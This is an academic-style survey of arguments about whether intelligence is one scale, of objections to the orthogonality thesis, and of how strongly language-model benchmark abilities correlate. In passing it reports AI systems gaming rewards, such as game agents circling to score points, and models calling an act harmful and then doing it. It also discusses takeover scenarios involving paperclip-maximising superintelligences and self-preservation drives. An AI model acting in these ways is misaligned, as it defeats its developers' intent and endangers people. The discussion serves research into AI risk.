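The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued against a single scale of intelligence and called the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly expected machines to be equally uneven. He observed that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outdo people at any physical task, but no single machine outdoes an average person at all of them.

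Kelly is right that the animals have no obvious order, but that doesn't rule out one mind being smarter than another. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball. The position requires separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and is therefore better at the position no matter how much each skill counts.

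This reply works only when one mind is much more capable than the other. If two equally capable minds differ independently in 20 skills, the chance that one is better at all 20 is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 1 in 524,000. Most pairs of similar minds could therefore be ranked only by deciding how much each skill counts.

Kelly also argued from engineering that a machine that does everything can't match specialised machines at their own tasks. This is a good argument when the machines have equal resources, but it doesn't rule out a generalist with a thousand times the resources beating an older specialist, or beating people, whose brains also have limited resources. Such trade-offs are also rare in human test scores.

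Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) draws a different conclusion from specialisation. Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute with Bostrom, expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translating, designing circuits and, above all, developing further AI services. Together they could do nearly anything, though none would need to be a general agent with its own goals. Asking how intelligent AI is would then make as little sense as asking how skilled an economy is. Companies have since built single models that translate, program and draft contracts, so AI is less specialised than Drexler expected. Still, his proposal shows that a set of systems can become more capable as a whole without any one of them becoming more intelligent.

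François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected more to what researchers were measuring than to their use of a scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two students reach the same standard in chess, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, they are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent. Deep Blue would score close to zero, because its programmers did nearly all of the learning. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, though, Chollet's requires averaging over a set of tasks, so it has the same problem of how to weight them.

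### The argument from strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems", because they far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others that most adults find easy. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. Two other philosophers, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further. They compare Schneider's point to climbing a mountain, where every climber passes the three-quarter mark but not by the same path. They doubt that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark at all. Their argument has four premises:

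1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody can classify and weight them all without making arbitrary choices.
4. Skill at one kind of task is often only weakly related to skill at another.

They conclude that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary and discards a huge amount of information. They suggest that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

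The definition of intelligence is ordinary, close to Bostrom's and to Legg and Hutter's, and the variety of goals and environments is hard to deny. Leike and Hutter's proofs support the claim about weights, because they show that even a careful mathematical attempt to avoid arbitrary choices failed. But arbitrary weights are harmless if every reasonable choice gives nearly the same ranking. Johnson and colleagues' three test batteries, for example, gave almost identical general factors. The argument therefore depends on whether abilities are weakly related, which has to be measured.

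The evidence on people is against Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed that humans have several separate intelligences, a view that is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. Machines' benchmark scores so far also tend to rise and fall together. Their case is much stronger when people are compared with machines. Recognising a cup in a cluttered kitchen and picking it up takes a great deal of processing, but nearly every adult can do it, so it barely affects the correlations among people's test scores. An IQ test for people can therefore leave this ability out without losing much, but the same test could miss an enormous gap in a machine's abilities.

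Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a single bizarre failure nor a high IQ score is strong evidence about a system's overall ability. Their example of bizarre failure comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet the program gives it an absurd label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, though critics have treated such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

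That advice is sound whether or not a single scale exists. Their prediction that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture is less well supported. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but even a system's weakest ability could be better than the human equivalent.

### When one number is good enough

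People use the idea of physical fitness without difficulty, even though a sprinter may be a poor long-distance swimmer. Someone who runs fast can usually also climb stairs, lift boxes and cycle better than average, so a doctor can call one patient fitter than another without deciding how to weigh press-ups against running.

Astral Codex Ten makes this reply by comparing intelligence to strength, arguing that if strength is a useful concept, so is intelligence. It describes concepts in general as "bundles of useful correlations". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother, because he would win nearly any test of strength. But there may be no answer to whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. The post gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical SAT scores, and 0.76 between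 the grip strength of people's two hands.

A simple model shows how much the reply depends on the size of the correlations. Suppose scores follow bell curves and one shared factor accounts for all the correlations between tests. The table gives the chance that, of two people, the one with more of the shared factor scores higher on a randomly chosen test.

| Lead on the shared factor | Tests correlate at 0.5 | Tests correlate at 0.1 |
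|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 76% | 59% |
| 3 standard deviations | 98% | 76% |

If the correlations between tests are 0.5, a person with a large lead wins almost all of them, as Tyson does against the grandmother. If they are only 0.1, the other person still wins about a quarter of the tests, even against a lead of three standard deviations. Astral Codex Ten accepts that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength and grip strength were unrelated and neither helped anyone win fights. By the same standard, a single number for AI would be useless if a model's results in mathematics did not help predict its results in programming or its performance at work.

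The reply can also fail when someone applies a correlation measured in one population to another. Running speed is a fair guide to a person's general fitness, but we can't use a car's top speed to predict whether it can climb a ladder. Correlations among existing AI systems may also not last, because they depend partly on developers' choices. If companies began to train each large model for a single profession, the correlations could weaken without any change in what it is possible to build, just as they could if customers in the robot factory started ordering different goals.

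Even when an average score is a good general guide, it is the wrong measure of a specific risk. A bank worried about theft should check whether an AI system can break into its computers rather than rely on the system's average score. One alternative is a profile of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates test questions on 18 dimensions of the abilities they demand, then uses the ratings to profile what each language model can do. Somebody still has to choose the dimensions, but a reader can see where a model is weak.

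### Scales without equal steps

Even if everybody agreed on how to rank AI systems, we would still not know how far apart they were. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal intervals, where one more point always represents the same amount of improvement. The Celsius scale has them, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

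*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show by how much. The remaining problems might be slightly or vastly harder than the solved ones.

More elaborate measures set their intervals by assumption. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and that an S-shaped curve converts this difference into a score. On the standard curve, a difference of −1 gives a score of 27%, 0 gives 50% and 2 gives 88%. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice as much progress as going from 27% to 50%. With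 a straight line instead, it would count as 1.65 times as much (38 points against 23). Lewis cites a comparison by Epoch in which a curve and a line with flat ends fitted the data about equally well.

Lewis considers changes in the benchmarks a more serious problem. The index seems to rise faster from about mid-2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Around the same time, researchers were introducing many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, which those models were good at. So the faster rise may partly reflect a change in the tests. He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, because the new models may really have improved faster.

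AI is now improving exponentially on at least one well-known measure, the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation group METR. Kelly had complained in 2017 that there was no evidence of such improvement on any measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, this increase of 426 minutes would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If every doubling counted equally, the increase would be about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 to get from one-minute tasks to 293-minute ones.

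Lewis thinks doublings are closer to what people mean by capability. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so steady progress through harder tasks would produce exponential growth in minutes. But he doesn't claim that doublings are the true unit. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, so scales based on the two liquids disagreed. Settling on a proper temperature scale took a long period of work on both theory and instruments, and AI has no comparable theory yet.

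Unequal steps on a scale weaken claims about the speed of progress much more than claims about which traits go together. Researchers can correlate ranks instead of scores, a method Spearman also introduced in 1904, and stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the ranks. The orthogonality thesis requires even less, only that some minds be more capable than others, whether or not anyone can say by how much.

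## Objections to the independence of intelligence and goals, 2012 to 2026

Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, but many critics think he can't leave out moral understanding. If abilities go together in machines as they do in people, a machine that far surpassed us in science and strategy would probably surpass us in ethics as well. It might then see that filling the world with paperclips is a mistake, and stop.

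### Whether moral truths would motivate a machine

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) lists three things that must be true for high intelligence to ensure that an agent acts morally: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true.

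Moral realism is the view that morality is objective. Moral internalism is the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

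Dung's main reply to the objection is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. MIRI later made the same point with its cube maker. Some language models have called an act harmful when asked and carried it out anyway. If moral facts are like mathematical facts, a brilliant machine could hardly miss them, but knowing them wouldn't necessarily make it care about them, just as knowing that 17 is prime doesn't make anyone care about 17.

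Dung argues that internalism doesn't close this gap, even though it makes caring a part of judging. A professor of ethics might explain flawlessly why cruelty is wrong and yet feel no reluctance to be cruel. Strict internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, and is perhaps only using the words as other people do. Internalism is likewise compatible with a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgement. Many internalists also hold weaker views, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are practically rational, or can be outweighed by other motives.

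A critic could answer that a machine unable to make genuine moral judgements lacks an ability, and so isn't fully superintelligent. That may be true, but lacking this ability need not make the machine any worse at achieving its goals.

In 2020 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that learning which facts matter morally may depend on the same capacities as learning which facts matter as evidence, so that removing one ability would damage the other. According to Dung, Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. The figures for people support this only weakly, since psychopathy is barely related to intelligence. Railton's hypothesis concerns independence in construction, and he does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

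If the Tall Order is true, the orthogonality thesis is false for superintelligent minds, and nobody has refuted the Tall Order. Häggström gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the danger from AI but doesn't remove it. Even a moral machine might not spare us. Häggström cites Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way.

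### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the thesis is true on one reading, but that the usual argument for AI risk needs a different reading. They set out the argument like this:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
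3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk of extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have and greater amounts of it. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

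They then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence in both, they doubt the second premise, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a mind that exceeded ours in nearly everything should be able to reconsider its goals too.

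If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a program that can widen the frame enough to consider robbing a bank should also be able to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they consider any line between those two thoughts arbitrary.

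Müller and Cannon's objection depends on whether abilities go together, because it assumes that a mind able to take a wide view of means can also take a wide view of ends. If those two abilities could be as unequal as Christopher's gift for languages and his other abilities were, a machine might be a brilliant strategist but incapable of questioning its goal, and the objection would fail. A strong general factor among machines would make the assumption more plausible, though it would not rule out such a machine.

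Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have, so his argument doesn't depend on intelligence existing without that ability. He asks what standard it would use to judge the goal. A machine that wanted paperclips would judge even a switch to preserving ecosystems by the number of paperclips that would result, as in Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would keep its top goal. Greater intelligence would improve its estimates of that number without giving it another standard.

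Such a machine would change its goal only to serve the goal it already had. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine does so, the AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine agrees for the sake of the paperclips.

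Häggström gives a related answer to the claim that a Go program can't have certain thoughts. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, but its intelligence keeps it from believing falsehoods, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad if the program still wins as many games. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "leaves less pleasure and more suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway. Only a kind of badness that would motivate any intelligent mind could stop it, so the objection again depends on the Tall Order.

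Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He therefore uses the instrumental meaning in both premises, which makes the argument valid again.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips couldn't rise above its interest in them. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later admitted that this was somewhat circular, because it assumes that such fixed final goals are possible. His answer works for an agent that judges everything, including changes to itself, by one fixed goal, but it is less clear whether a superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

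People don't obviously have fixed final goals, and they change their minds about what to live for. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want rather than from superior intelligence. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking about them (a hunger striker who has decided not to eat is still hungry).

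Dung also offers evidence from machines. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for certain results, and it learns to earn more reward. Developers can train systems to earn almost any reward, including foolish ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to score points by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. But Dung treats the reward as the system's goal, while MIRI expects training to produce goals that merely coincided with reward during training. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn the broad abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward, since training on the score of one video game probably wouldn't teach it chemistry.

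Müller and Cannon consider relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, as one way to rescue the argument for AI risk. They say a relativist would have to admit that human extinction is bad only by the relativist's own standards. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost daily. The independence thesis doesn't require relativism, because someone can believe both that cruelty is objectively wrong and that an intelligent machine might not care.

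The other way to save the risk argument is to assume that the machine would lack moral motivation. Müller and Cannon object that this assumption would need a substantial defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They are right that the risk argument doesn't need the full thesis, because it requires only that a superintelligence could have some dangerous goal. But for the same reason, the defence only has to show that a superintelligence might lack moral motivation, not that every superintelligence would.

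The objection rules out only a careless version of the argument, which assumes that a machine thinks broadly enough to be powerful but too narrowly to question a silly goal. A defender has to accept that the machine could question the goal and explain why it would keep it. Häggström explains this well for machines with one fixed goal, but he has not shown what would happen to a machine with several loosely held goals, which might come into conflict as it reflected on them.

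### Possible minds and likely minds

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects mainly to how people use the orthogonality thesis. It argues that when challenged, they defend the modest claim that a clever machine could have almost any goal, but at other times they write as if the thesis showed that a clever machine would probably have a bad one.

One way to make that leap is to treat building an AI as a random draw. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a goal chosen at random would almost certainly be dangerous. The post quotes Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asking why, without a specific reason, "we should believe we will hit the target". But developers don't choose their machines at random. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, yet most printed books make sense because their writers intended them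 to.

The post suggests several ways intelligence and good conduct might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want machines compatible with human life, and these may be about as easy to build as any other kind. Copying evolved brains could be the most practical route to advanced AI, and the copies might inherit human motives. Or a machine may need some social feeling of its own to predict social behaviour well. The post takes no position on how likely any of these is.

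Defenders can reply that the thesis is only one step in a longer argument. Arbital states only that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal. In the Arbital discussion *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko questioned how informative such a claim is. The reply was that the claim isn't enough on its own, since the same reasoning would show that some AI prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. But it should unsettle people who start by asking what "AIs" will want and guess that they will mostly want to be left alone. Geraschenko agreed that the claim counts against the idea that all AIs must want the same thing, but pointed out that this idea isn't the only alternative to orthogonality.

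Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can end up caring mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He proposes replacing orthogonality with the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If his angle worked like the angles between Thurstone's factors, 80 degrees would mean a correlation of 0.17, which happens to be what Anglim and colleagues found between intelligence and openness.

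Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't believe that education improves people morally, since knowledge would only make them better at getting what they already wanted. He thinks education has also improved people's goals, and credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. He says that most of the first-rate scientists despised Nazism, and that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer people.

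The war is weak evidence. Many of the physicists who helped the Allies had fled Nazi persecution, so their help does little to show whether cleverness had made them kind, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The argument from education is better, but the choice it offers is too strict. Education may improve people because it works on sympathies they already have, as Hume would have expected. Someone who thinks so can welcome more education for people and still doubt that it would improve a machine with no sympathies.

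Aaronson makes his best point when he asks whether ChatGPT's goal is to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next piece of text, both, or neither. If future machines also have partial or changeable goals, Häggström's account of why a paperclip maker would keep its goal may not apply to them. Aaronson still put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. In a 2025 blog post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he announced a debate with Soares on the orthogonality thesis.

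This objection is correct that the possibility of bad goals doesn't make them likely, and careful defenders accept it. But it doesn't support optimism, because it doesn't show that good goals are likely either. Estimating the odds requires evidence about how developers train machines.

### Intelligence as its own goal

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström describes a machine's goal as moving through the space of possible goals while the machine reflects. The goal can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at true morality if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of resting places, in which case designers would have to start the machine near a good one.

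The British philosopher Nick Land also thinks that goals tend to converge, but on the pursuit of intelligence rather than on morality. In blog posts from the 2010s, he held that the only real purposes are what the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called basic AI drives, the means covered by instrumental convergence, such as self-preservation. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his reason, that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so Land is claiming that every end began as a useful means. He thinks that intelligence is the means that improves all the others, and that advanced minds will pursue more of it for its own sake.

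The premise about nature is plausible. Curiosity presumably helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, and people now study distant galaxies just to know about them. But evolution also turned other means, such as friendship, into ends, so the history of human values doesn't support intelligence alone as a goal. Pollack draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, we are free to choose our goals, and we might choose to love our neighbours.

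*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a blog post, restates Land's view as a prediction about competition. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible. But it predicts that machines that value intelligence for its own sake will outcompete those with what it calls dumb goals.

Suppose one machine puts all its resources into becoming more capable and grows by 10% a year, while another diverts enough to making paperclips to slow its growth to 9%. If they start out equal, the first will be about 96 times as large as the second after 500 years. The second machine could keep up by putting off making paperclips and investing everything in growth. The post argues that it would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to keep the concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed, and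 refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips.

These burdens may be real, but nobody has measured them, and a definition of a paperclip needn't take up much of a superintelligence's memory. Selection can also work against intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so a simple machine that copies itself quickly might beat a cleverer one that copies itself slowly. A commenter on the post pointed out that ants thrive without being very intelligent. The reply was that ants are not competing with us to control the future, and that people could change their surroundings faster than ants can adapt. That shows that intelligence wins some contests, but not that the winners must value it for its own sake.

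The prediction also depends on the competition continuing. One machine might win early, prevent any rival from arising, and then make paperclips without competition. The post treats this as the strongest objection and replies that a machine in sole control would still need great intelligence to repair itself and watch for threats. But the machine could value intelligence only as a means to those ends, as a dictator may need an excellent intelligence service for the same reasons without having espionage as a final goal.

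The post cites humans as evidence, since minds with simple evolved drives went on to build rockets and particle accelerators. This suggests that goals broaden as abilities grow, but it doesn't show whether they broaden towards intelligence itself. In the personality studies, the nearest thing to such a goal is perhaps interest in ideas, which is modestly linked with intelligence.

The post names results that would count against its claim, such as increasingly capable models keeping their original training targets even as their concepts changed greatly, or machines devoted to intelligence regularly losing, in complex environments, to machines with narrow goals. One sympathetic commenter still had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on. For now it is a conjecture about which minds would remain after a long contest. It does not contradict Bostrom, because the post accepts that other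 minds are possible. The post also acknowledges that the claim would not be good news for people, because a machine that wanted only to become more intelligent might want our resources for that purpose.

### Minds that don't divide neatly

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, took a position between Land's and Yudkowsky's in 2024. She argues that some parts of a mind change as it becomes more intelligent, but don't settle on the same final state in every mind. She rejects both the claim that all minds converge on one goal as they become more intelligent and the claim that a mind divides into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. She calls her view the obliqueness thesis, because an oblique line is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another.

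Taylor's target is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which she takes to imply a claim about the length of an agent's program:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

The formula adds the length of the planner, the length of the goal's definition, and a constant for the code that connects them. Suppose a planner takes 1,000,000 bits, a definition of paperclips takes 5,000, and the connecting code takes 1,000. The whole agent then takes 1,006,000 bits. Suppose the same planner instead has the goal of finding elegant proofs. Defining an elegant proof from scratch might take 50,000 bits, so the formula predicts an agent of 1,051,000 bits. But a planner that already does mathematics has most of the concepts and might need only 2,000 more bits for the definition, so the agent would take 1,003,000. Some goals therefore need less extra code in a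 given planner than others, and if shorter programs are easier to find, those goals should turn up more often.

This example contradicts Taylor's formula but not the strong form as stated on Arbital, which is only the claim that a goal adds no extra difficulty of its own. The goal in the example is easier to pursue than the formula predicts, and Taylor needs harder ones to refute the strong form.

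Intelligence and goals might not be fully independent, because learning can change the concepts that define a goal. Suppose a machine has the final goal of protecting fish, and its list of fish includes salmon and lungfish. It then studies evolution and learns that lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon, so any branch of the family tree that contains both kinds of fish also contains cows. It could start protecting cows, stop protecting lungfish, or keep the old list. No further fact about animals will settle which of these choices fits its original goal.

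Taylor expects a growing mind to face many such choices, because a goal has to be about something, and a mind's ideas about what exists change as it gets cleverer. The mind could translate its goals easily if a new theory only added detail to the old one, but relativity changed Newton's account of what space and time are. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying goals across such a change. One could pick the translation that distorts the old goal least, but the measure of distortion seems to be a matter of preference too.

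A commenter on her post objected that the failure to find a method so far is weak evidence that none exists. The machine could also keep its old list. Biologists know that "fish" isn't a natural group, but they can still use the category when ordering food, and doing so doesn't seem to make them worse at biology. Keeping a crude category alongside a good theory may be inelegant, but it is possible.

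Taylor's other arguments are about telling beliefs and values apart. Suppose a farmer thinks a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. Rice is worth 6 to her in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while wheat is worth 2 in either. Her expected values are 3 for rice and 2 for wheat, so she plants rice. Her neighbour thinks a wet year has a probability of two-thirds, but he values any crop half as much as she does in a wet year and the same as she does in a dry one. His expected values are 2 for rice (2/3 × 3) and about 1.33 for wheat (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2), so he plants rice too. His expected value for any crop will be two-thirds of hers, so they will always rank crops in the same order.

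We can't tell which of the two farmers expects more rain by looking at what they plant. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too, since an observer can always explain the same choices by assuming different beliefs and adjusting the values to match. This is one of her weaker arguments, as she partly concedes. The farmers' choices may be identical, but each farmer could still have values that are stored separately from beliefs, just as the robots in the factory had a switch on the back whether or not a customer could see it.

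She also uses a model called logical induction, in which a program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it proves more theorems. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so no amount of thinking forces the program to one answer. The program still adjusts their probabilities to fit its other beliefs. Taylor suspects that values are often like this, and people's values sometimes are. After years of reflection, for example, someone may come to think that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's, without learning any new fact that made it so.

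Commenters on Taylor's post mostly defended the weak form of the thesis. One argued that an agent of any intelligence could have any coherent goal about things that really exist. Taylor herself thinks that something like a paperclip maker is probably possible. According to Dung, refuting the thesis requires showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Taylor instead argues that growing abilities disturb goals, so her argument does not refute the thesis as a claim about what is possible.

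Taylor's argument is a stronger objection to independence in construction. If she is right, developers can't expect a goal they install to stay the same as they make the machine more intelligent. Another commenter argued that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, would be no less important, provided that different superintelligences could still end up with different values. Taylor disagreed, because people would have less influence over the result and the values that survived would only be translations of ours.

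Taylor guessed that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which would make them almost parallel, but she admitted that she didn't know exactly what question she was answering. A commenter guessed 60 degrees.

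## How strongly the abilities of language models correlate, 2023 to 2026

No standard test measures how well a machine questions its goals, but Müller and Cannon's objection would be stronger if machines' abilities generally correlated. Since 2023, researchers have checked this by treating each language model like a person taking an IQ test and each benchmark like one part of the test.

### Three factors or one

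*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, ranging in size from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one, even after a penalty for added complexity. The factors were comprehension (for example, answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as arithmetic problems) and language modelling, which is mostly predicting the next word of ordinary text.

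*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered 591 models and 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities like those psychologists find in people, but a statistical model with those four did not work. Instead, one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, alongside a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

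Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues used four direct tests of language modelling, and Ilić and Gignac used none. Eight of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues tested had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. This tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50), presumably because practice at answering questions makes a model worse at continuing an ordinary web page. This is some evidence, though from only eight tuned models, that developers can improve one ability while making another worse.

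Ilić and Gignac's tests, by contrast, were unusually alike. Nine of the 12 came from one collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU, and three of those nine, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, and that they had no tests of spatial ability.

The two teams also used different statistics. Burnell and colleagues placed their axes much as Thurstone did, which divides whatever all the tasks share among the factors. Among the resulting factors, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlated at 0.22 with language modelling. One higher factor could produce the same figures if it correlated at almost 1 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, because Spearman's product rule would then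 put the correlation between reasoning and language modelling at 0.51 × 0.43, or 0.22. The data therefore also fit a general factor nearly identical to comprehension, though 29 models are too few to be confident in either description.

Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that they cite for people. One reason is that the models' tests are more reliable, because models don't get tired and researchers can ask them hundreds of questions per test. Their typical reliability was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.78 for the parts of a human IQ test. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises a human correlation of 0.48 to 0.48 / 0.78 = 0.62, and the models' average to 0.73 / 0.97 = 0.75. Better measurement would then account for about half of the gap.

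### Later measurements

Most analyses from 2026 have also found one large dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest dimension accounted for almost 70% of the variance, although two smaller ones were also larger than random data would produce. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 entries on a public leaderboard.

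| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

These percentages, like those for people, are only roughly comparable because the methods and tests differ. The number of models can also be misleading. Zhu counted a model more than once if it appeared at several reasoning settings, and many of the 3,862 models on Ilić and Gignac's original list were slight variations on one another. They cut the list to 591 and got much the same results with longer versions. Even so, all the percentages except that of Burnell and colleagues are above the 40 to 60% that is usual for people.

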